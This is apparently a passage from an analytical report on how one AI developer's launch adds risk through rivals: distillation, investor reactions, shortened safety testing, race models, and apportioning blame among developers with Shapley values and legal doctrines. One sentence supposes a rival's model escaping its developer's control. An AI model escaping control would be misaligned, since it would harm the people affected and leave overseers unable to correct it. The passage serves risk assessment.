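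Suppose Cedar could have gained 4 of the 6 points by copying Birch's model. Then Alder's transcripts saved Cedar only one month, and Cedar loses only that month if Alder blocks it. If Birch blocks it too, Cedar loses all three months. 许 reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument when it urges other developers to build defenses.

The timing formula from the previous section converts the months into harm. Here is a complete estimate with invented figures:

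| Question | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts taken | 2 million | 5 million |
| Gain on the hacking test | 4 points | 8 points |
| Yearly chance of a severe incident through Cedar's model | 1.5%, if some caution transfers | 2%, if none does |
| Months saved at 2 points a month | 2 | 4 |
| Months saved after subtracting 1.5 that Cedar could have saved by copying Birch | 0.5 | 2.5 |
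| Risk added by distillation | 0.06 percentage points | 0.42 percentage points |

If Alder's direct risk is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, distillation adds between about 0.06 and 0.4 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the months saved, since the low and high estimates differ by a factor of five, while those for the yearly chance of an incident differ by a third. Finding out what else Cedar could have copied would therefore help Alder more than a more exact count of transcripts.

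### A loss to the company and a risk to the world

Developers have a commercial reason to emphasize distillation, because the copies compete with their products. They are also more comfortable discussing fraud committed against them, such as the copying of their models through fake accounts, than their own role in speeding up rivals by demonstrating a capability.

Anthropic's policy goals also give it a reason to prefer a high estimate of distillation's effect. Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports to China, and critics of those limits point to the rapid progress of Chinese companies. Anthropic answers, perhaps correctly, that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

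On the other hand, distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. This shows that Anthropic will bear a cost to stop copying, but not which motive mattered more, since a company that cared only about its future sales might do the same.

Anthropic's securities filing of October 26, 2026, describes distillation as a risk to the company. As *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes it, copying could make Anthropic's products less distinctive, let competitors launch cheaper ones, reproduce capabilities without its safety controls, and raise national security concerns. According to Mowshowitz, the direct reason for concern in the August risk report is that a copy may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

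Both documents mention the missing safeguards, but they measure different losses. A cheap copy of Claude's customer-service skills could cost shareholders a lot and add almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe. A copy of its hacking skills that only one criminal group uses could add a lot to that risk and cost shareholders almost nothing. Neither the number of exchanges nor a score for fixing software bugs distinguishes between these cases. The useful results for a risk assessment are those on hacking, biology and refusals.

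### The case that distillation is ordinary

Distillation is also a standard way to build smaller and cheaper models, and Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distill their own. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. The commentary also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Cheap models can benefit people who can't afford the originals, and an assessor should count that benefit if the evidence supports it.

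SCSP considers authorization "the key distinction" between standard practice and the campaigns it describes. Authorization may determine who is at fault, but it has little to do with risk. If Alder sold Cedar a license to train on Alder's answers, Cedar would save just as many months. An assessment limited to fraudulent accounts would omit licensed training, as well as any copying by American rivals, who are mostly absent from the public accusations.

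Defenses against distillation can also disadvantage other users. Mowshowitz firmly opposes companies letting rivals distill their models, but points out that preventing it means users see less of a model's reasoning, which some want to read to check what the model is doing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That could mislead a legitimate customer the developer flagged by mistake, a problem researchers raised about Fable's original hidden safeguard.

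Sources disagree about how much of rivals' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". SCSP credits the companies with real engineering gains and warns that benchmark data can't separate these from the effects of copying. Using Epoch AI's index, SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the gap widened while the copying was under way. It might have widened more without the copying, but distillation wasn't enough for the Chinese companies to keep pace.

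The advisory's account of DeepSeek also leaves room for other explanations. It lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month after R1, so the list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The original R1 was notable for rivaling OpenAI's o1, which isn't on the list. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are listed, to train R1, but neither is a reasoning model. Their answers may have saved DeepSeek work on other parts of the training, but they are unlikely to explain how DeepSeek learned to build a reasoning model.

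## Estimating the effect on investment and on rivals' haste

Alder has logs of Cedar's questions, but no such record of how Dogwood's investors and Elm's managers react to the news of Alder's launch. The investors put in money and the managers cut tests, so an assessor needs different evidence for each reaction. Investment shows up in share prices and funding rounds, while haste would show up in testing schedules, which companies rarely publish.

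### What share prices can show

Economists measure investors' reaction to news with an **event study**. They compare a share's return just after the news with the return they would have expected without it:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose Birch's shares have a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. In the three days after Alder's launch, the market rises 1% and Birch's shares rise 5.5%. The market's rise accounts for 1.5 points of that, so the abnormal return is 4%. If Birch was worth $200 billion before the launch, the launch may have added $8 billion to its value.

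A single launch is weak evidence, because Birch may have signed a large contract that week. Economists therefore average over many launches and check how often randomly chosen dates give an equally large result.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from January 2024 to April 2026 to rank companies by how closely their shares followed growth in AI use. In the five days around a leading developer's release, the most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. They also cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found a gap of about 5% after the launch of ChatGPT between companies whose workers' tasks were more exposed to AI and those whose workers' tasks were less exposed.

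Neither result measures funding for AI developers. Retailers are among the most exposed companies in the first study, and a rise in a retailer's share price after a launch doesn't mean the retailer has started training models.

Borrowing costs are more relevant here, since companies often borrow to build data centers. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields (the interest rates investors accept) around 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

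The result depends on which releases one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight models. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points after closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero. Corporate bonds followed a similar pattern, so one could argue that closed releases make data centers slightly cheaper to finance and open ones make them more expensive. But Björkegren lists several other explanations, including that the release dates coincided by chance with other market movements. Alder should choose its sample of past launches before looking at the prices.

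Many AI companies have no share price, and funding data are harder to use than share prices. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) uses four analyses of annual data to look for changes after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Three failed a basic check because the trends they compared already differed before the launch. The fourth found no change in employment growth after the launch. Very large deals also made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, so a few investors' decisions can dominate a year's total.

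### DeepSeek's R1 and Nvidia's share price

When DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Its reported training costs were also very low. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17% between January 24 and 27 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts the loss at nearly $600 billion.

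The broad US market fell only 1.5%. Even if Nvidia's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, that would explain 3 of the 17 percentage points they fell. But an event study of the first two days after R1's release would have excluded the fall, because investors reacted only after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Companies were also reporting earnings that week. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the price changes as estimates of R1's effect, or even as upper limits on it.

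But chip sales then rose, with Nvidia's revenue growing from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion to 7.49 trillion tokens in the year after R1's release. Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, the tendency for people to use so much more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use that total consumption rises.

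So investors' first guess was probably wrong, but that doesn't mean R1 increased spending. Without R1, Nvidia's revenue might have reached $70 billion or $95 billion. An assessor would have concluded from the share price that R1 slowed the field and from the later revenue that it sped the field up, but neither figure shows what spending would have been without R1.

A launch can also take money away from rivals. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US market again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. Two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Other news that week, including renewed fighting between the US and Iran, may also have moved prices. Still, if Alder's launch makes it harder for Cedar to raise money, an assessor should subtract Cedar's loss from any gain to Dogwood.

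### From money to earlier capability

Estimating harm takes much more than a good estimate of the change in share prices. A higher share price gives a company no cash until it sells new shares or borrows more cheaply, and that money adds to the harm only if the company spends it on research rather than on serving customers. If chipmakers have already sold all they can produce, the extra demand may raise chip prices without adding many chips.

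More computing power also brings diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, and that the period lasts 18 months at full speed. With m times as much research computing throughout, its length in months becomes:

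T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √m)

Doubling the computing power shortens the period by 3.6 months, while an extra 10% shortens it by 16 days. Suppose Alder's launch leads investors to give the field 10% more money, and half of that increase reaches research computing. Capabilities then arrive about eight days sooner. Gan assumed the rate of diminishing returns rather than estimating it, so eight days is a rough figure. But the calculation suggests that a single launch has to attract a lot of money to speed up capabilities much through investment. A developer whose launches attract money year after year could have a much larger effect.

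Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 was a clearer investment signal than most product launches, because it gave investors detailed accounts as well as a product to assess. The money Anthropic raised pays for its own models, so the risks from those models are a direct effect of the sale. The indirect effect is any extra money other AI companies could raise because of the sale. One could estimate it by comparing the terms investors offered those companies before and after. The effect would be hard to isolate with an event study, because Anthropic's filing had been public since October and investors had weeks to react.

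The listing should at least make Anthropic's later launches easier to study. Before it, Taboga had to track Anthropic's value through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. But a rise in Anthropic's share price after a launch wouldn't show that Dogwood could raise more money, because investors might have sold shares in Dogwood's competitors, or in Dogwood itself, to buy Anthropic's.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

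The best-documented case of haste began with ChatGPT. Google had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots, but by February 2023 it had asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT" (Fortune 2023, citing CNBC). Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, write in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) that competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google created a fast-track "green lane" for this purpose.

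This is stronger evidence than a pair of release dates, because the memo names the cause and the green lane was a change in procedure. But it doesn't show which checks Google shortened or whether its products became more dangerous as a result.

Tests of ChatGPT's capabilities wouldn't have predicted Google's reaction, because OpenAI's customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and Google was responding to the product's popularity. To forecast how much Elm will rush, Alder therefore needs to estimate how many of Elm's customers might leave, as well as what its own model can do.

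Imbrie and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar one. They count the delay as a costly signal, an action that is credible because the sender gives something up by taking it. Anthropic avoided starting a rush, but OpenAI started one anyway, so it is hard to say how much the delay achieved.

### Testing times since 2025

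In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless.

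Competition is only one plausible cause. Companies can automate tests that people used to run by hand, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation of models. A count of days also doesn't measure how many testers worked on each model. The tester's complaint is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't simply become more efficient.

Late or missing system cards are easier to count, but they are weaker evidence, because a company can finish its tests and still publish the card late. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it released the model in March 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model.

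Release dates are easy to misread too. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* describes OpenAI's release of o3-mini on January 31, 2025, as a response to R1, but OpenAI had said in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January. R1 may have affected the price or the features, but it probably didn't change the date much.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). This shows how quickly a rival can redirect its staff, though OpenAI didn't have to skip any safety tests to do it.

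### An estimate for Elm

Elm planned 13 weeks of testing and did three. Suppose its model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and that each week of testing has a 15% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The chance of missing an existing flaw is 12% after 13 weeks (0.85¹³) and 61% after three (0.85³). If a missed flaw has a 10% chance of causing a severe incident each year, the shorter testing raises Elm's yearly risk of such an incident from 0.06% to 0.31%.

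Elm might have made the cut without Alder's launch. If Alder thinks there is a 40% chance that Elm would otherwise have kept to its plan, the launch adds 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1 percentage points, which equals Alder's direct risk in the earlier example. All these inputs are invented, and real testers rarely know their weekly chance of finding a flaw. They could estimate it by planting known flaws in a model and recording how long the team takes to find them.

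Elm's model also reaches the market ten weeks early. That belongs in the calculation of months saved, and Alder shouldn't count it again here.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how knowledge about rivals can change how much safety developers choose. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

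A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. For values of μ below e, the chance of disaster is:

- 1 − μ/(en) if no team knows any team's capability, including its own;
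- 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if each team knows only its own;
- 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if every team knows everyone's.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams. (The first row uses the longer formulas for large μ.)

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

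When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, because the second team is less willing to risk a disaster to win.

Rivals learn roughly how capable Alder is from its launch. If they previously knew only their own capabilities, their situation becomes closer to the one in the last column. This raises the risk when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but lowers it when enmity is low and skill matters little.

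Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for today's developers. In the model, the race ends with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, but Alder, Birch and Elm all keep releasing AI models, and any of them can do harm. A team in the model also learns nothing useful from its rival's work except how far ahead the rival is, which rules out the demonstration effect on Birch. Safety can only slow a team down in the model, whereas real customers sometimes reward restraint. After Anthropic held to its red lines in a dispute with the US military, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The percentages therefore have little value as forecasts, but the model gives a reason to expect more haste between close competitors.

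Gan's model drops the assumption of a single winner and lets any developer cause a catastrophe. In this model, if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow down, because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. Rivals in the 2013 model learn who is ahead, whereas in Gan's they learn each other's methods. Learning that Alder is ahead gives Elm a reason to hurry, but full access to Alder's methods would remove that lead.

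People playing a simplified race behaved partly as these theories suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own chance of a setback. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

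Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. The effect of falling behind was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the pattern holds for companies, Elm may react more to seeing Alder cut its tests than to seeing Alder ahead. But the players risked only their own winnings, while Elm's managers would also risk a hospital's computers.

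### Rivals that become more careful

A launch can also make other people more careful. Anthropic says other developers now widely use some of its alignment methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and other companies followed.

The order of events fits imitation, but the companies may instead have been keeping a promise to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta and Amazon published theirs that month. Anthropic's example may have shaped what governments asked for. That would still count as an indirect benefit, but of Anthropic's policy rather than of any model.

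Regulation is just as hard to trace to one launch. Axios quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who attributes growing support for mandatory testing to evidence that chatbots have harmed children. If Congress passed such a law a month after Alder's launch, Alder would deserve little credit unless legislators had changed their votes or the text because of the launch.

The case for warning defenders is stronger, because a launch can tell them exactly what to fix. Ding models a developer that can publish proof of a danger, knowing that a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. If defenders' work lowers the risk of an accident by σ, and a faster rival raises it by d with probability x, then:

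change in risk = d × x − σ

If σ is 1 point and d is 1.5 points, the warning reduces risk as long as the probability that the rival speeds up is below two-thirds.

Ding also shows when a warning is itself evidence of a benefit. Suppose Alder's only gain from warning is fewer accidents. Alder also bears the cost of preparing the warning and the loss from a faster rival, so it will warn only if doing so lowers the total risk. This reasoning fails if Alder also gains publicity or sales. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and if that is even partly right, the announcement isn't proof that Anthropic expected a net reduction in risk. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

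A confidential warning may avoid some of this harm. In Ding's model, adding a private channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Competition can still leave defenders less time to act. *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)* models how long a developer should let defenders prepare before a release. In that model, the best waiting period is longer for a bigger jump in capability but shorter when the developer loses more by waiting. Elm's arrival in the market would increase what Alder loses by waiting.

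### Evidence worth collecting

To check whether Alder's launch made Elm rush its testing, an outside evaluator could compare what Elm did with a plan Elm had recorded before the launch. The plan would need to include the tests, the staff hours and the results that would stop a release. A single case of reduced testing might have a cause other than competition. If testing was cut after rivals' surprise launches but not at other times, competition would be the likely explanation.

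The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, could help with these estimates. Gan points out that it neither limits speed nor imposes penalties, but it does commit the companies to safety audits. If auditors compared planned tests with completed ones, they would produce the missing records.

A developer that claims a good influence needs the same kind of records. Alder could list the safeguards Elm used before the launch, then check which safeguards Elm added afterwards, whether Elm cited Alder's work, and whether a law already required them. Alder should also test whether the new safeguards work, since Elm could copy the name of a classifier without matching its accuracy. For defenders, Alder should count the serious flaws they fixed sooner than they had planned.

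## Dividing responsibility among several developers

Suppose a criminal uses Birch's model to shut down a hospital, and Birch would never have built that model without Alder's launch. When Alder compares the expected outcomes with and without the launch, it should count all the harm that comes through Birch's model. After the attack, a court or the public will want to know how much of that harm Alder has to answer for, which requires a separate figure because Birch's managers also made a choice.

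### Where "it would have happened anyway" goes wrong

Before a release, Alder makes the comparison known as the but-for test: would the harm have happened without this party's act? The test suits a single decision, but when used to divide a harm among several parties, it can produce shares that add up to far less or far more than the whole harm.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release hacking models without safeguards on the same day. An attack then causes 10 units of harm, and either model would have been enough to carry it out. Without Alder's model the harm would still have been 10, so Alder's share is 0 under a test that counts only the harm a developer's release added. Birch's share is 0 for the same reason, and neither developer is responsible for the attack under this test.

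Suppose that Alder demonstrates automated hacking, Birch copies it without safeguards, and an attack that needed both steps causes a harm of 10. Under the test, each developer is responsible for the full 10, because the harm would not have happened if either step had been missing. The total is then 20, twice the actual harm.

In a standard legal example, two careless campers start fires that merge and burn down a lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Strictly applied, the but-for test clears both campers, though courts hold both liable. Ferey and Dehez (2016) explain in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* that the test goes wrong because it measures only what changes when one party leaves the full group. A camper who adds nothing to a fire that is already big enough might have caused all the damage if the other camper had stayed at home.

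One fix is the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of acts. Alder's and Birch's models were each sufficient alone, so both developers count as causes. But the test only determines whether a developer is a cause, not its share of the responsibility, and a developer might be one of thirty causes.

The zero result is convenient for developers. Williams and colleagues examined clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has already done so, and the reasoning behind those clauses is much the same.

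### Averaging over every order

The **Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and record how much harm each adds when it joins. A party's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

share of i = average over all orders of [v(i and those before i) − v(those before i)]

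Here v(S) is the harm that would occur if only the parties in group S acted.

When either company's model is enough for the attack, whoever joins first adds 10 and the other adds 0. Alder and Birch are each first in one of the two orders, so each bears 5. When the attack needs both companies' models, whoever joins first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each again bears 5. The shares total 10 in both cases.

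Suppose Cedar, one of three developers, distills a hacking model and publishes it without safeguards. Cedar needs answers from a teacher model, and either Alder's or Birch's would work equally well. The harm of 10 therefore requires Cedar and at least one of the other two.

| Order of joining | Developer that adds the 10 |
|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | Cedar |
| Birch, Alder, Cedar | Cedar |
| Alder, Cedar, Birch | Cedar |
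| Birch, Cedar, Alder | Cedar |
| Cedar, Alder, Birch | Alder |
| Cedar, Birch, Alder | Birch |

Cedar bears two-thirds of the harm, about 6.7 out of 10, and Alder and Birch bear one-sixth each, about 1.7. The but-for test would have assigned all 10 to Cedar and none to Alder or Birch. Ferey and Dehez find the same proportions for three firms that poison a fish pond, where 75 units of a chemical are lethal and the firms pour in 50, 30 and 30 units.

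Each teacher's share shrinks quickly as the number of possible teachers grows, but it never reaches zero. If any one of five would have been enough, each bears 0.33 and Cedar bears 8.3. It seems fair that the claim that somebody else would have done it anyway reduces a developer's share without eliminating it.

The same arithmetic assigns a large share of the responsibility to a pioneer that nobody could have replaced. If Alder's demonstration was necessary and any of five imitators could have turned it into an attack, Alder bears 8.3 and each imitator bears 0.33.

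### What the calculation assumes

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. First, the shares add up to the whole harm. Second, a party that never adds any harm gets a share of zero. Third, two parties that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares. Fourth, dividing two harms separately and adding each party's shares gives the same result as dividing the two harms together. The fourth condition lets Alder work out its share of the harm through Birch and its share of the harm through Cedar, then add the two.

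The inputs are harder to obtain, because the calculation needs a harm figure for every possible combination of developers. Three developers can form seven combinations, and ten can form 1,023. In each case, only one combination describes a world that anyone has observed.

The assessor also has to decide which parties to include. If the assessor counts the criminal as a third necessary party alongside Alder and Birch, each bears 3.3, so Alder's share falls from 5 even though its conduct hasn't changed. If Birch instead sets up two subsidiaries, either of which could have done the copying, their combined share is 3.3, compared with 5 for Birch alone, and Alder's share rises to 6.7. The assessor should settle the list of parties before calculating shares, and treat companies under common control as one party.

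More seriously, the calculation leaves out intention, foresight and duty. When the attack needs both a demonstration and a careless copy, Alder and Birch each bear 5, even if Alder's safeguards were excellent and Birch broke a promise to a government to test the model.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, reintroduce fault by giving each party a weight. If a court thought Birch four times as culpable as Alder, weights of 1 and 4 would assign 2 of this harm to Alder and 8 to Birch. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that weighting matches a procedure that American legal scholars recommend, in which a court apportions a harm first by causation and then by responsibility. The court still has to judge the weights itself, because no formula shows that Birch was four times as culpable rather than twice.

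### Two gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a case in which two men shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither man's act changed the outcome. In an earlier book, he had argued that each man acted wrongly because the two together did harm. He called this answer a mistake in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). He now thought that, judged purely by results, the pair acted wrongly but neither man did so individually. In his view, blame depends instead on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder and are as much to blame as a lone killer would be.

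Under this standard, Alder is to blame if it had good reason to expect an attack, even though Birch also released an unguarded model on the same day. If Birch and Elm skip the same tests, they are equally to blame, even if only Elm's model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. An assessor can use this standard before anything has gone wrong, but a method that starts by dividing up a harm can't be used until the harm has occurred.

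It is harder to say what a developer should do when it is sure its rival will release. Parfit's answer depends on how much worse things turn out if only one of them holds back. If they turn out no worse, each should hold back as long as there is the slightest chance that the other will too. If they turn out somewhat worse, each has to predict what the other will do. Developers usually describe their own position as one where holding back alone would make things worse.

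Parfit also discusses gunmen who agree beforehand that both will shoot. The death wasn't yet inevitable when they agreed, because neither would have fired without the other's promise, so each did wrong by agreeing. Competing developers rarely make such agreements. But if Alder announces that it will match any rival's weaker safeguards, and Birch weakens its own partly because it expects Alder to follow, Alder's announcement helped lead Birch to act, as each gunman's promise helped lead the other to shoot.

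### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, measures how close each party came to being decisive. A party's **degree of responsibility** is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make its act decisive. In an election won 6 to 5, each winning voter was already decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11 to 0, five others would have had to switch first, so N is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

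When either Alder's or Birch's model is enough for the attack, each company has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When the attack needs both, each has a degree of 1. When Cedar needs one of two teachers, Cedar has a degree of 1 and each teacher has 1/2, for a total of 2. The degrees are not shares of a total, so they can't be used to divide costs among the companies. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

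Chockler and Halpern's method handles one situation better than the Shapley value does. Suppose Cedar copied only Alder, but would have turned to Birch if Alder had blocked it. The Shapley calculation still gives Birch 1.7, even though Cedar never used Birch's model. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle, and by the same reasoning Birch's is also 0.

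They also define a **degree of blame**, which is a party's average degree of responsibility across all the situations it thought possible before it acted. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and no marksman knows which, the marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that before its launch, Alder, the pioneer, estimates a 20% chance that the launch will be decisive for an attack through Birch (degree 1), a 10% chance of an attack that another company's launch would have led to anyway (degree 1/2), and a 70% chance of no such attack. Its degree of blame is then 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25. If competent forecasters would have put the first two chances at 40% and 20%, Alder's degree of blame is 0.5 when measured against what it should have believed. Chockler and Halpern allow for either standard, and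 point out that a lawyer would argue for what the party should have known. Under that standard, a developer cannot reduce its blame by failing to investigate the risk.

Another of their examples fits acceleration particularly well. A farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbor catches a cold, which costs $300. The chance that the neighbor would not have caught it without the spray is 10/30, so the farmer's share of the loss is $100. In the earlier timing example, Birch had its model in month 9 instead of month 12 because of Alder's launch, which raised the chance of an incident through that model from 2.0% to 2.5%. If we know only that an incident happened, the chance that it depended on the launch is 0.5/2.5, or 20%.

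An investigator would also know the date of the attack. Without Alder's launch, Birch wouldn't yet have had the model in month 10 but would have had it by month 20. An investigator may therefore learn more about Alder's part in an incident from its date than from any forecast made before the launch, provided there is good evidence of when Birch would otherwise have finished.

Halpern adds in a later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), that people's judgments about causes depend on what is normal. Distillation is common in the industry, and publishing a hacking model without safeguards is less common, which may be why people would more readily blame Cedar for the missing safeguards than for the copying.

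### What courts have tried

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, whom Chockler and Halpern discuss, describe someone who starts a fire by throwing a lit cigarette into the bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. In Hart and Honoré's view, only the second person caused the forest fire, because a free and deliberate act came between the cigarette and the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern would also count the first person as a cause if the second person wouldn't have started a fire otherwise.

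Hart and Honoré's rule has the same drawback as the free-choice test for including effects. It would clear Birch as well as Alder, because the criminal chose to attack the hospital. It can distinguish between developers only when the harm is an accident. If Elm skips tests and its model then escapes its control, the rule would clear Alder, because Elm chose to skip the tests, but not Elm, because no deliberate act came between the skipped tests and the damage.

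Courts have also dealt with harms whose source nobody can identify. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), two women alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't show which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California ruled, by four votes to three, that each producer could be liable in proportion to its share of the market.

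This rule could work if investigators knew that a criminal had used one of several similar models but couldn't tell which. It doesn't work for a demonstration, because Alder's later sales don't indicate whose launch persuaded Birch. For distillation, the division might be based on transcripts instead of sales. If Cedar took three million transcripts from Alder and one million from Birch, the teachers' 3.3 could be divided into 2.5 for Alder and 0.8 for Birch. That would be rough, because each extra transcript tends to add less than the one before.

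Ferey and Dehez quote an asbestos example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 100 units of exposure cause lung cancer and 21 defendants each supplied 5 units, 105 in total. The worker would have become ill even if any one defendant had supplied none. A leading American restatement of the law still treats every exposure before the disease as a cause, and the Shapley value gives each defendant a 1/21 share.

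Imitation could have this structure. If Birch's engineers learned a method from 21 companies' publications, and any 20 of them would have been enough, each company could say that its own paper made no difference. Green also raises a case in which one defendant supplied all 100 units and another supplied 5. The Shapley value assigns the second defendant nothing, because its 5 units never change the outcome. A minor paper published alongside a complete recipe would likewise get no share of the responsibility.

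A hypothetical case with a pioneer, an imitator and a distiller helps compare these approaches. Alder launches a hacking model with good safeguards. Because of that launch, Birch rebuilds the capability and Cedar distills it, and both publish their models without safeguards. A criminal who could have used either copy causes 10 units of harm.

| | Alder, the pioneer | Birch, the imitator | Cedar, the distiller |
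|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Parfit's view of blame | To blame only if it had reason to expect unguarded copies | To blame if it had reason to expect an attack | To blame if it had reason to expect an attack |
| Intervening free act | Cleared by its rivals' choices | Cleared by the criminal's choice | Cleared by the criminal's choice |
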